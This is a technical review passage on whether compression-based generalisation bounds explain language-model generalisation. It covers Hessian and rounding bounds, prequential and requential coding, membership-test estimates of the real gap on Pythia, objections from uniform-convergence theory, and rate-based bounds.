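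The LLC itself is also hard to measure. Urdshals and colleagues estimated it by letting the weights wander near their trained values under noisy gradient steps and recording the average rise in loss. A spring-like penalty with strength γ = 300 kept the weights close, and the loss had a weight of nβ = 30. If the loss is quadratic, the estimate should be

½·Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + γ/(nβ))

which is half the effective dimensionality with a threshold of 10. Directions with much smaller curvature add only a little each, though there may be billions of them. Chen and Murfet reach a similar conclusion from another direction. They show, under some assumptions, that practical LLC estimates are insensitive to weaker patterns in the data, and that the choice of β acts as a resolution dial.

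### Why language models don't have such a bound yet

The closest result for transformers is Lintilhac and Shaikh's. They studied a tiny transformer with one attention head per layer that learns functions of bit strings. They built a set of weights by hand, bounded its norm and the trace of its Hessian, and assumed that training finds a solution where both are no larger. In experiments, trained models had values about two orders of magnitude smaller.

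For one function of 20 bits, the bound became non-vacuous at 8,192 training examples, or 0.8% of all possible inputs. But this version uses a measured value for how much the curvature changes under noise. The fully proved version needs about 2 billion examples, nearly 2,000 times the number of possible inputs.

Other language-model papers use curvature bounds only as motivation. *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) derives one to support a method for choosing training data. It measures flatness by the sum of 1/λ_i, with a small constant added to each eigenvalue. That sum depends mostly on the flattest directions, which add almost nothing to K, so a model could look much flatter by this measure yet have nearly the same bound.

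A bound with equal noise in every direction would be easy to calculate for a large model, but it would probably be no tighter than a bound based on rounding the weights. If the loss tolerates noise equal to 10% of a typical weight, the divergence from a zero-centred prior of the best width is ½·log₂(101), or about 3.3 bits per weight. This is close to the 4 bits per weight in the bound that Finzi and colleagues calculated for Pythia.

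A much better bound requires wider noise in flat directions, and most directions must be extremely flat. For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, with a loss range of 13 nats and σ = 0.02, the curvature threshold is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. In Granziol's run on news articles, the value representing nearly all the eigenvalues of a 70-billion-parameter model was about 70 times higher, which would require about 3 bits per weight. As noted earlier, the true curvature may be much lower.

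If it is, the saving could be large. For example, if the eigenvalues fall in proportion to 1/k and only 1% of them lie above the threshold, the first term of K is about 0.04 bits per weight, a hundredth of the number of bits used by 4-bit rounding. Finding out would require reliably measuring billions of tiny eigenvalues and having a practical way to add noise along the corresponding directions.

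## Can a model be described in fewer bits than its quantised weights take?

A model can be described in fewer bits than its quantised weights take if the description records how the model learned instead of listing its weights. Rounding each weight separately takes at least 1 bit per weight, and the bounds for Pythia used 4. Qiu and colleagues got down to about 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal language models, and lower in some experiments. Their code length depends on how the predictions of two models differ during training. It does not use the Hessian, so the curvature of the loss around the final weights does not affect it.

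The method grew out of prequential coding, which describes a model through its training data. Finzi and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on compute-optimal models, had used a shortcut based on it to estimate how much information a model contains, but the estimates, though plausible, are not valid bounds.

### Sending the data instead of the weights

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a trained model to a receiver. Both have the same training program and random seed, so they start with the same untrained model. The sender also has three batches of text of 1,000 tokens each.

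The untrained model has a loss of 15 bits per token on the first batch, so the sender can use its probabilities to compress the batch to 15,000 bits. The receiver decompresses the batch using the same probabilities. Both then train their copies of the model on it, and the copies stay identical because the program and the seed are the same. The loss on the second batch is 10 bits per token, so the second message takes 10,000 bits. After another round of training, the loss on the third batch is 8 bits per token, and the third message takes 8,000 bits. Both train once more, and the receiver then has exactly the sender's final model, after 33,000 bits in total.

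The length of a prequential code is the sum of the model's losses on each batch just before training on it. On a plot of training loss against tokens, this is the area under the curve. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied the method to image classifiers, encoding only the labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they compressed the labels to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original size, with a network that classified 99.5% of the test images correctly.

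Text is much less predictable than digit labels. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter with an average loss of 4 bits has a prequential code of 80 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits each weight takes at full precision. In the bound for compute-optimal models, the complexity C would equal the average loss, about 2.8 nats, and the term C log V alone would be 30 nats. Most of the bits in the code record which words happened to occur in the training text, and even a perfect model couldn't avoid them, because its loss would equal the entropy of the text.

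### Subtracting the final loss

Finzi and colleagues tried to remove the part of the prequential code that describes the text. Suppose the final model in the example averages a loss of 7 bits per token on the three batches. Someone who already had that model could store the text in 21,000 bits, so the other 12,000 bits of the code would seem to describe the model.

For training on D tokens, their estimate is that the information in the model is at most

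Σ_k (R_k − R_D)

where R_k is the loss after k tokens and R_D is the final loss. This is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at its final value.

The Chinchilla scaling law gives the growth of this area. For a fixed model size, only the term B/k^β changes during training, so the loss after k tokens exceeds the final loss by B(k^(−β) − D^(−β)). Adding this up over all D tokens gives approximately

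B·D^(1−β)/(1−β) − B·D^(1−β) = (β/(1−β))·B·D^(1−β)

This assumes that the loss partway through a long run equals the final loss of a shorter run, which is roughly true for a single pass over the data.

The estimate grows more slowly than D, so the complexity C falls as D^(−β). The bound's √C terms shrink most slowly, so the predicted generalisation gap is of order D^(−β/2). With β = 0.45, ten times more data would cut the gap by about 40%. Under 4-bit rounding, by contrast, C stays constant as compute-optimal models grow.

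For the Pythia models, Finzi and colleagues fitted the estimate as about 6×10⁵·N^(0.5±0.1). Compute-optimal training keeps D proportional to N, so the exponent should be 1 − β. The refitted Chinchilla law has β = 0.452, which gives an exponent of 0.55 and agrees with the Pythia fit. The original law has β = 0.285, which gives 0.72, above the fitted range.

If we read its output as bits, the fitted formula gives 19 bits per parameter at 1 billion parameters and 5.5 at 12 billion, the size of the largest Pythia model. The estimated description is therefore longer than the 4-bit weights for every Pythia model. The formula falls to 4 bits per parameter at about 22 billion parameters. Finzi and colleagues put this crossover at about 20 billion in one place and 30 billion in another, and both are within the uncertainty in the exponent. If we fix the curve's value at 1 billion parameters, exponents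 between 0.4 and 0.6 put the crossover between 13 and 49 billion. All of these sizes are beyond the range of the data, so the predicted advantage over rounding is an extrapolation.

### Why the subtraction doesn't give a valid bound

Qiu and colleagues object that the subtraction is only a heuristic, because it provides no way to compress and decompress a model. The bound requires a description from which the model can be rebuilt, but the 12,000 bits in the example are just the difference between two file sizes.

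The subtraction is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Up to small terms, the model's complexity equals the complexity of the data and model together minus the complexity of the data given the model. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain that the measured code lengths are only upper limits on these two complexities, so their difference may not be an upper limit on the model's complexity. Suppose the shortest program takes 30,000 bits for the data and model together and 15,000 for the data given the model. The model's complexity is then about 15,000 bits. But if the second measured length exceeds its minimum by 3,000 bits more than the first does, subtracting gives only 12,000.

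The estimate can be far too low to describe the trained weights. If the training text consists of uniformly random tokens, there is nothing to learn, so the loss never falls and the estimate is about zero. But training still changes the weights, and different random datasets produce different weights, so zero bits can't specify which ones resulted. At best, the estimate measures the information needed to describe some model that predicts equally well, which in this case could be the untrained one.

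Under an extra condition, the loss-curve estimate does limit the length of a valid code. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) study training with a fixed seed, where the data determine the final weights exactly. They consider a code designed for the whole range of weights that training could have produced from the same inputs with different labels, and prove that its average length is at most the average loss-curve estimate. The proof assumes that the final model gives the training labels at least as high a probability as anyone could who knew the exact weights and how training works.

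Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, and say that it fails when the model underfits. They leave large-scale pretraining as an open question, but averaging their condition suggests that it fails there. The averaged condition requires the total training loss to be no higher than the entropy of the labels minus the information that the weights contain about them. For a language model, the text takes the place of the labels, and after a single pass over the data the training loss is above the entropy of the text.

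Their experiments were on image classifiers. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the estimate had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured generalisation gap. Three of the 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100 had a negative estimate, which is impossible for a length. All three had a training accuracy below 25%. The estimate can therefore be a good guide to which networks generalise without being valid in a bound.

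### Choosing among the model's own samples

Qiu and colleagues' requential coding produces a real code by changing what the model trains on. A receiver who wants a good language model doesn't need the exact training text, so the sender can choose whichever text of the same kind takes the fewest bits to describe.

The method uses a student, which is the model that the code describes, and a teacher, a second model that normally trains on real text. The sender has both models, while the receiver has only the student. At each step, both sides use a shared random number generator to sample the same numbered list of candidate batches from the student's predictions. The sender compares the two models' probabilities for the candidates and picks one, using a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher. The sender transmits only that batch's number. The receiver regenerates the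 batch, and both sides train the student on it before the next step.

Suppose, for a single word, that the student gives "tea" a probability of 1/2, and "coffee" and "milk" 1/4 each, while the teacher gives "coffee" 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The sender goes down the list of the student's samples and accepts each with a probability equal to the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, divided by the largest such ratio, which is 2. That probability is 1/4 for "tea", 1 for "coffee" and 1/2 for "milk". The chance that a candidate is a given word and is accepted is therefore 1/8 for "tea", 1/4 for "coffee" and 1/8 for "milk". These chances are proportional to the teacher's probabilities, so the accepted words follow the teacher's distribution exactly. They add up to 1/2, so the sender goes through two candidates on average.

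Using the student's probabilities to compress a word sampled from the teacher, as in prequential coding, would take 1.75 bits on average. The teacher's uncertainty about the next word accounts for 1.5 of these bits. The other 0.25 bits are the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(teacher‖student), and the best selection rules come close to this message length. If the models agree completely, the sender always accepts the first candidate, and the message contains no information.

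### The length of the code

With the selection rule that Qiu and colleagues analyse, the number j of the accepted candidate satisfies

average of log₂ j ≤ KL + 1.53

where KL is the divergence for the whole batch, in bits. The receiver also has to know where each number ends. They use the Elias delta code, which takes at most log₂ j + 2·log₂(1 + log₂ j) + 1 bits for the number j. Combining the two gives

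average message length ≤ KL + 2·log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits

and the description of the student is all the messages together. It doesn't depend on the number of weights or on the randomness of the text.

If each token were coded separately, the last two terms would far exceed the divergence. At a code length of 1 bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, the divergence averages 0.05 bits per token, while the overhead for a one-token message is over 5 bits. For a batch of 524,288 tokens, the size Qiu and colleagues used in their larger runs, the divergence is about 26,000 bits and the overhead is only 35 bits.

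With large batches, though, the sender can't run the search. It needs about 2^KL candidates, and 2^26,000 is far beyond any computer. Instead of transmitting a model, Qiu and colleagues sample the student's training text directly from the teacher, which has the same effect, and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. The bound still holds because it requires only that the code exists.

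The formula gives an average code length, but the bound depends on the actual length for the particular student. Qiu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the total length varies around the sum of the averages. For a model with 100 million parameters, they estimate that the difference is under 1% of the total with 99% probability. Strictly, the remaining 1% probability should be added to the chance that the final bound fails.

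The code is fixed in advance, as required, even though the teacher has seen the training data, because the receiver's program contains only the student's starting point, the training procedure and the random seed. The data affect only which messages the sender chooses.

### Choosing the teacher

The simplest teacher is the finished model, kept fixed throughout. The divergence at each step is then roughly the student's current loss minus the final loss, and the total is about the area that Finzi and colleagues calculated. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* therefore treats their estimate as an approximation to requential coding with a fixed teacher. The estimate is invalid for the original model but roughly right for a copy trained on the original's samples, if the copy learns about as fast from those samples as from real text.

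The code is much shorter if the teacher improves along with the student, because the teacher is then always only slightly ahead. The code length is the area between the two models' loss curves. Qiu and colleagues start both models from the same weights and train the teacher on real data with the same settings. They shorten the code further by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps, since the student would otherwise use bits to follow random fluctuations.

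They also use iso-loss projection, in which they periodically pause the student, reset the teacher to a copy of it, and train the teacher on real data until it regains its previous loss. The new teacher performs as well as the old one but usually disagrees less with the student. The pauses don't lengthen the code, but the teacher uses up real data during them. In the bounds, D is the number of real tokens the teacher has seen, which is larger than the number of sampled tokens the student has trained on.

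In tests on models with 100 million parameters, the cost per token was 10 to 100 times lower than with prequential coding. On all three datasets, the total code was shorter than the weights stored at 4 bits each. The loss-curve estimate for the same models was well above the prequential code length.

### Bounds per character and per token

Qiu and colleagues put these code lengths into the theorem that Finzi and colleagues proved for compute-optimal models. The resulting bounds for the three datasets are not directly comparable, because a token is a different unit in each.

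| Data | One token | Vocabulary | Uniform guessing (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | one character | 96 | 4.56 |
| CIFAR-5M (small images) | one greyscale pixel | 256 | 5.55 |
| FineWeb (web pages) | one GPT-2 token | 50,257 | 10.82 |

On 2 billion characters of OpenWebText, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 nats per character for a student with 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 for one with 247 million. If the weights are rounded instead, the bound gets worse as the model grows. At 4 bits per weight, the two main terms of the penalty add up to 0.08 nats for the smaller model and 2.39 for the larger, even if rounding doesn't increase the loss.

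When the amount of text grows with the model, at 20 real characters per parameter, the certified gap for the 247-million-parameter model is 0.26 nats per character. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would give a gap of at least 1.16. By the theorem, a gap of 0.26 means that the code takes at most about half a bit per parameter, which is less than any method that rounds each weight separately can reach.

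Most of the 0.26-nat gap comes from the √(2C) term. The theorem's proof replaces a smaller expression with this term, and keeping the smaller expression would reduce the gap to about 0.17 nats.

Much of the apparent improvement over the Pythia penalty of about 2 nats comes from measuring in nats per character instead of per token. A GPT-2 token is about four characters of English, so a gap of 0.26 nats per character is about 1 nat per GPT-2 token, roughly half the Pythia penalty. The bound of 1.38 nats per character is about 5.5 nats per GPT-2 token, which is worse than the roughly 4 nats that 4-bit rounding gives for a compute-optimal model with a training loss of 2 nats. The models trained on characters were smaller than most of the Pythia models and saw less text, so they had a higher loss to begin with.

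FineWeb allows a fairer comparison, since its vocabulary is almost the same size as Pythia's. At 1 bit per parameter, the two main terms of the penalty add up to 0.64 nats, compared with 2.03 at 4 bits. The requential bound is tighter than the 4-bit bound on FineWeb, even though Qiu and colleagues favoured the latter by assuming that rounding does no damage.

They didn't compare it with coarser rounding. At 2 bits per weight, the same two terms come to 1.12 nats and rounding raised Llama 2's loss by about 0.2 nats, so the total would still be about twice as large. Models trained with 1-bit weights would be closer, since their files are about the same size. That comparison would depend on how much the coarse weights raise their loss and how much learning from samples raises the student's.

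The number of bits per parameter also falls as compute-optimal models grow. In the experiments, which went up to 1 billion parameters on FineWeb, it followed a power law for the five largest models on each dataset. Finzi and colleagues predicted this trend from the loss-curve estimate, and a valid code now supports it. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the certified gap would vanish with scale if the power law continued. The theorem covers each student they trained, but the vanishing gap is extrapolated from five model sizes.

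### Larger models, ensembles and repeated data

Qiu and colleagues measured how many bits larger models needed to reach the final loss of the smallest model. The number of bits fell as the number of parameters grew by about two orders of magnitude, and the largest models needed much less than 1 bit per parameter. Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach the target loss after fewer tokens and fewer messages. However, a larger model that trains for longer to reach its own, lower loss can still have a longer code in total.

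Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, showed the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues trained ensembles of one, two, four or eight students, each with 77 million parameters, on a single stream of samples from one teacher. The students in an ensemble differed only in their random initialisation, so one set of messages was enough to rebuild all of them. The eight-student ensemble followed the teacher more closely than a single student did, and reached the single student's final loss with a shorter code, despite having eight times as many parameters.

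They acknowledge that part of the improvement comes from computing power. The receiver has to train whichever model the code describes, so a larger model or ensemble means more computation during decompression. A small model's code might also shrink if a larger model helped to compress its training text.

When Qiu and colleagues trained for several passes over the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened. The training loss kept falling, but each repetition added to the code while D stayed at 100 million. They present this as a prediction of overfitting, but some of the worsening comes from the method, which only ever adds messages, even if the student later forgets what it learned from earlier ones. They suggest that removing forgotten information could shorten the code considerably, but they don't have a way to do it.

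### The bound covers the student

None of these bounds applies to the teacher, the model trained on real text in the ordinary way. Qiu and colleagues regard the student as a compressed version of the teacher, much as a quantised model is a compressed version of the original. The comparison is fair for the purposes of the theorem, since the bounds for Pythia also cover only the quantised models.

Anyone can round a finished model's weights, but requential coding needs a new training run. If only a model's final weights are available, as with LLaMA2, the teacher would have to stay fixed, and the code would be several times longer. EleutherAI has published Pythia's intermediate checkpoints, which could serve as a series of improving teachers. Calculating the code length would then take about a third more computation than training the student normally.

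The student is trained only on samples from the teacher, so it may not learn a passage that the teacher has memorised but rarely generates. A small certified gap for the student therefore doesn't rule out memorisation in the teacher.

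## Do the bounds explain why language models generalise?

The bounds explain generalisation only in a weak sense. They prove that memorisation can't account for all of a language model's low training loss, but they allow a generalisation gap tens of times larger than models seem to have. For a compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters and 4-bit weights, the bound on the gap is about 2.2 nats per token. Indirect evidence from the Pythia models suggests that the real gap is less than a tenth of a nat.

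### How large is the real gap?

Finzi and colleagues call the real generalisation gap extremely small but give no figure. One way to estimate it is a membership test, which uses a model's loss on a document to guess whether the document was in its training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that such tests on Pythia have done barely better than chance.

Suppose that the average loss per token is normally distributed across documents with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. If the gap between training and held-out loss were 2 nats, a random training document would have a lower loss than a random held-out document 99.8% of the time. If the gap were 0.05 nats, this would happen 53% of the time. A result barely above chance therefore suggests a gap of about 0.05 nats or less, and the certified gap is at least 40 times larger. If the standard deviation were 1 nat, the ratio would be about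 20.

The researchers attribute their result to the size of the corpus, the nearly single pass over it, and the unclear boundary between training and held-out text. If some held-out passages closely resemble training text, the gap on entirely new text could be larger.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used a more direct method in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. They measured how much a model's loss on a batch of text fell after training on it, then subtracted the fall in its loss on held-out text over the same period. For example, if the loss on the batch fell by 0.15 nats and the held-out loss fell by 0.10, training on that batch accounts for 0.05 nats of the fall. This effect, averaged over all batches, is the generalisation gap if the training and held-out text come from the same source.

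They applied the method to the Pythia models during the first pass over a deduplicated version of the Pile. Every batch had some effect immediately after the model trained on it, but many of these effects were no longer statistically significant by the end of the pass. The most recent batches had the largest remaining effects, so much of the gap probably comes from text that the model hasn't yet forgotten.

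Only about 100 sequences represented each group of 1,000 training steps, so a statistically insignificant effect may not be zero. Larger models also memorised more. By the end of the pass, the 12-billion-parameter model had trained on about 17 tokens per parameter, so it is the most comparable to the compute-optimal bound.

### What would count as an explanation?

A bound could explain generalisation by being lower than the loss of random guessing, by following the right trend as models grow, or by ranking models in the right order.

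| Bound | Below guessing | Trend with model size | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded GPT-2 and LLaMA2, fixed text | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| Rounded Pythia, compute-optimal | Yes | Right for the loss, nearly flat for the gap | Right, but no better than training loss |
| Requential coding | Yes | Right for the sizes tested | Right for the sizes tested |

A bound can beat random guessing and still allow poor generalisation. A model with a training loss of 2 nats typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 7, and a bound of 4 nats allows that to fall to 1 in 55 on redrawn tokens.

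The trend with model size is a harder test. On a fixed amount of text, the bounds for rounded GPT-2 and LLaMA2 models get worse as the models get larger, although larger models predict new text better. Larger models do have a larger generalisation gap, if the memorisation that Lesci and colleagues measured is a guide, but the bounds exaggerate the difference so much that the smallest model has the best bound.

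Finzi and colleagues point out that when the training text grows with the model, the generalisation gap must shrink at least as fast as the reducible part of the training loss. Otherwise the gap would eventually dominate the test loss, which nobody has observed. A certified gap that levels off above 2 nats doesn't show that the actual gap shrinks. The requential bounds do keep shrinking over the sizes that Qiu and colleagues tested.

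Finzi and colleagues speculate that the real generalisation gap shrinks as D^(−β), the same rate as the data term of the Chinchilla law, so the gap could be hidden inside that term. Their theorem gives only the slower rate D^(−β/2). They also concede that a training curve can show that a model's complexity is low, but not why.

Ranking models is a weaker test of the bounds than it seems. For compute-optimal Pythia models, the complexity penalty is nearly the same at every size, so the bound ranks the models in the same order as their training losses. After a single pass over the data, training loss already predicts test loss well, and the penalty has little to correct. The penalty matters more when training repeats the data, because the training loss then keeps falling while the requential bound gets worse.

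Among rounded copies of the same LLaMA2 model, the bounds prefer the coarser ones, although finer rounding does less damage.

### How tight could a bound based on file size be?

A bound that uses only the length of a model's description must hold for every model with a description of that length, including some very bad ones. Suppose every token in a text is a fair coin toss, and the model's description lists the results of some tosses. With 4 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, the description can list one toss in five. The model predicts the listed result at those positions and gives each side a probability of one half elsewhere.

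With the best amount of smoothing for this description length, the loss is 0.13 nats for a correct prediction and 12.9 nats for a wrong one. The training loss at the listed positions is therefore 0.13 nats. If we redraw the tosses, half the predictions are wrong and the average loss at those positions rises to 6.5 nats. The gap over the whole text is a fifth of this difference, about 1.3 nats.

The main term in the compute-optimal bound is about 1.8 nats for the same description length. Without more information about the model or the text, a sharper inequality could therefore lower it by at most about half a nat. The better option is to shorten the description, as prequential coding does.

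### Objections to this kind of bound

Uniform convergence means that the training loss is close to the expected loss for every model in some set at once. The union bound over all possible descriptions is a uniform convergence result. In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed a classifier that generalises well even though no uniform convergence result can show that it does.

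Each input in the example has two parts, a signal that determines the label and random noise in very many dimensions. Training takes one gradient step from zero, so the weights become a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). On a new input, the signal gives a clear score for the correct label. The noise hardly affects the score, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The test error is therefore close to zero.

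However, the weights also contain a copy of the noise from every training example. If we reverse the sign of the noise in each example and leave its signal and label unchanged, the new dataset is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. If the signal adds 4 to the score for the correct label and the copied noise now subtracts 32, the total is −28, and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

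A description-length bound based on Hoeffding's inequality must hold for almost every dataset, and it limits the gap between empirical and expected error in both directions. On the reversed data, the classifier's error is 100% while its expected error is almost zero, so the margin has to be close to 100% for any code fixed in advance.

One way around this is to use a one-sided bound. The measured error on the reversed data is too high, which is harmless because a generalisation bound only needs to rule out measured errors that are too low. The inequality that Finzi and colleagues proved does only that, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the inequality's penalty still counts every bit of copied noise.

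The other way is to certify a simpler model. Setting the noise weights to zero gives an equally accurate classifier with a short description. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy argued in 2020 that uniform convergence can still be useful when applied to such a surrogate. Bounds for rounded language models do something similar, but they certify a model that people may not use.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, asked whether any bound can be tight for every learning algorithm and every source of data. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a model fits the 100 training examples perfectly. If it is also right about the other 900, its error over all 1,000 inputs is zero. If the other labels were set by coin tosses, its error is about 45%. The model and the training data are the same in both cases, so a bound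 calculated from them is also the same, and it can't be close to both errors.

"Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found" proves that when the class of models is too rich for the training data to identify the right one, no bound based only on the training data and the learned model can be tight for all learning algorithms and data sources. Even a bound that also takes the learning algorithm into account cannot be tight on all data sources if the algorithm learns some of them well.

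This doesn't rule out a tight bound for language models, because a bound can be tight on text even if it is loose on coin tosses. A tight bound on text needs a prior that gives high probability to the models that training on text produces.

### Do priors matched to the data solve the problem?

Bounds that use data-independent priors are still far from tight on text. Requential coding comes closest so far, because it gives a short code to any model that learns gradually from predictions like its own. Its certified gap for a compute-optimal model was equivalent to about 1 nat per GPT-2 token.

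We can also fit the prior to part of the training data and apply the bound to the rest. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained an image classifier on half of their CIFAR-10 training set, then used SubLoRA to describe a further adjustment learned from other images. The classifier had a test error of 15.0% and a bound of 20.2%. But the adjustment with the best bound took only about 30 bytes to describe, and it improved the classifier marginally, if at all. The bound was therefore mostly a held-out test of the starting classifier.

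The same thing would probably happen with a language model if the prior contained a checkpoint from halfway through training. If the loss follows the Chinchilla law with β = 0.45, only about 9% of the area between the loss curve and its final value lies in the second half, so a prequential code of 1 bit per parameter would shrink to about 0.09 bits. Only half the tokens would be left for the bound, so the complexity C would fall less, to about a fifth of its original value, and C log V would fall from 0.38 to 0.07 nats.

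This bound would be much tighter, but it would take everything learned in the first half as given and certify only that a small further improvement generalises. If we kept moving the checkpoint later, the bound would eventually become an ordinary held-out test.

### From the certified model to the deployed one

The useful bounds for language models cover smoothed and rounded copies, or students trained on samples from the original. Bazinet and colleagues found a way to transfer a bound from such a surrogate to the target model that people want to use. If the target is wrong on an input, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two models disagree, so

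target error ≤ surrogate error + rate of disagreement

Measuring how often two models disagree doesn't require labels. If neither model was trained on the data used to measure disagreement, a simple test-set inequality bounds the disagreement rate on new data, and the bound doesn't depend on the target model's size.

They tried this on GPT2 and DistilBERT, a smaller language model, after training both to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The surrogates kept the pretrained weights and added a SubLoRA adjustment of about 2 kilobytes. The experiment used a Huber loss with a maximum of 0.18.

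| Model | Surrogate's test loss | Surrogate's bound | Target's test loss | Target's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.059 |
| GPT2 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.152 |

GPT2 has the lower test loss but a much looser bound, 15 times its actual loss. Bazinet and colleagues also trained the surrogates on the disagreement data, so the bound had to count the surrogate's description length twice. This favoured very short descriptions, even when they made the surrogate worse.

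They call both bounds non-vacuous because the bounds are below 0.18, the loss of a model that is certain and always wrong. If the Huber loss measures the distance between 1 and the probability of the correct label, as its maximum suggests, a model that always gives both labels equal probability has a loss of 0.08. By that standard, only the DistilBERT bound is informative.

Transferring a bound from a rounded model to the original may loosen the bound much less. For both models, Bazinet and colleagues found 4-bit versions whose certified disagreement with the original was only about 2%.

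The method is less useful for the pretraining loss. Its main advantage is that it can use unlabelled data, which are easier to get than labelled data, but in next-token prediction the text already contains the labels. Anyone with fresh text for measuring disagreement could instead measure the deployed model's loss on it. Bazinet and colleagues suggest extending their method to text generation with the token-level bound, but they haven't done so.

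### Bounds that give rates instead of numbers

Other researchers have derived formulas for how the error should change with the amount of text, the model size and the context length. These formulas contain unknown constants or quantities that are hard to measure, and nobody appears to have calculated a non-vacuous value from them for a real language model.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, bound how much worse a trained model is than the best model with the same architecture. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their limit for a model with N parameters, trained on n sequences of m tokens, is

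√(N/(nm)) + √(1/m)

plus a term for differences between the sequences. The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. It assumes that distant tokens in a sequence are almost independent, that the loss and the weights are bounded, and that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss.

The total number of tokens is nm, so the first term is √(1/20), or about 0.22, for every compute-optimal model. The second term doesn't shrink with more sequences. The term for differences between sequences could be larger than either. It is four times the loss range multiplied by a measure of how much token probabilities vary from one sequence to another. If the range is 13 nats and the measure is 0.02, this term adds about 1 nat.

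Li and colleagues checked the trends on nine models with 2 million to 310 million parameters, trained on Chinese text. More and longer sequences improved test perplexity, as the formula predicts. But the largest model had a perplexity of 1.05 (0.05 nats per token), which is implausibly low for ordinary prose and may mean that many test tokens were padding. A model trained on 64-token sequences had a perplexity of 316,024 on 512-token ones, far worse than the 6,400 it would get by guessing uniformly from its vocabulary. These results provide little evidence about the generalisation gap in ordinary pretraining.

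Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, make stronger assumptions about the text. In their model, the score of each possible next token has two parts. One comes from a function that all documents share, which represents general features of language. The other comes from a function that is different for each document, which represents its topic or context. With n documents of length T and a vocabulary of size V, the excess loss is at most roughly

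V/n + n^(−2β₁/(2β₁+d₁)) + T^(−2β₂/(2β₂+d₂))

plus a small term that depends on V. Here β₁ and β₂ describe how smooth the two functions are, and d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions of their inputs.

For OpenWebText, V/n is only 0.006, but the second term can fall extremely slowly as the number of documents grows. If the shared function depends on four tokens, each represented by 10 numbers, d₁ is 40. With β₁ = 1, halving the second term then takes about 2 million times as many documents. The third term falls as documents get longer, because an attention layer can estimate a document's own function by averaging what followed similar passages earlier in the document.

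The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum, and it covers only the prediction of the last token in each document. Kong and colleagues say that their model isn't meant to generate text, since it can't make most tokens extremely unlikely, as they are in real language. They don't evaluate their bound on a trained model.

Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, assume that each token depends only on a limited number of previous ones, and that the model's weights and outputs are bounded. Their refined bound on the average generalisation gap is

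(2B + log V)·√( τ·I/(2D) )

where B is the limit on the outputs, D is the number of training tokens and I is the mutual information between the training data and the learned weights. The factor τ measures how long it takes for the recent context to stop influencing the text.

We can estimate the bound for a compute-optimal model with 4-bit weights and a context of 1,024 tokens. The mutual information can't exceed the description length, so I/(2D) is at most 0.069. Replacing the whole context takes at least 1,024 steps, and the definition of τ multiplies this by at least 4, so τ is at least 4,096. Even with B = 1, the lowest value the theorem allows, the formula gives 12.8 × √(4,096 × 0.069), or over 200 nats. The bound would be useful only if I were much smaller.

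Kavian and colleagues tested only the predicted effect of context length. They trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with contexts of 2 to 128 tokens. Longer contexts reduced both the training and test losses over most of this range, but the training loss fell more, so the gap between them widened. On a time series converted to 20 symbols, the gap grew from about 0.07 to 0.17 nats, while the test loss stopped improving at a context length of about 32.
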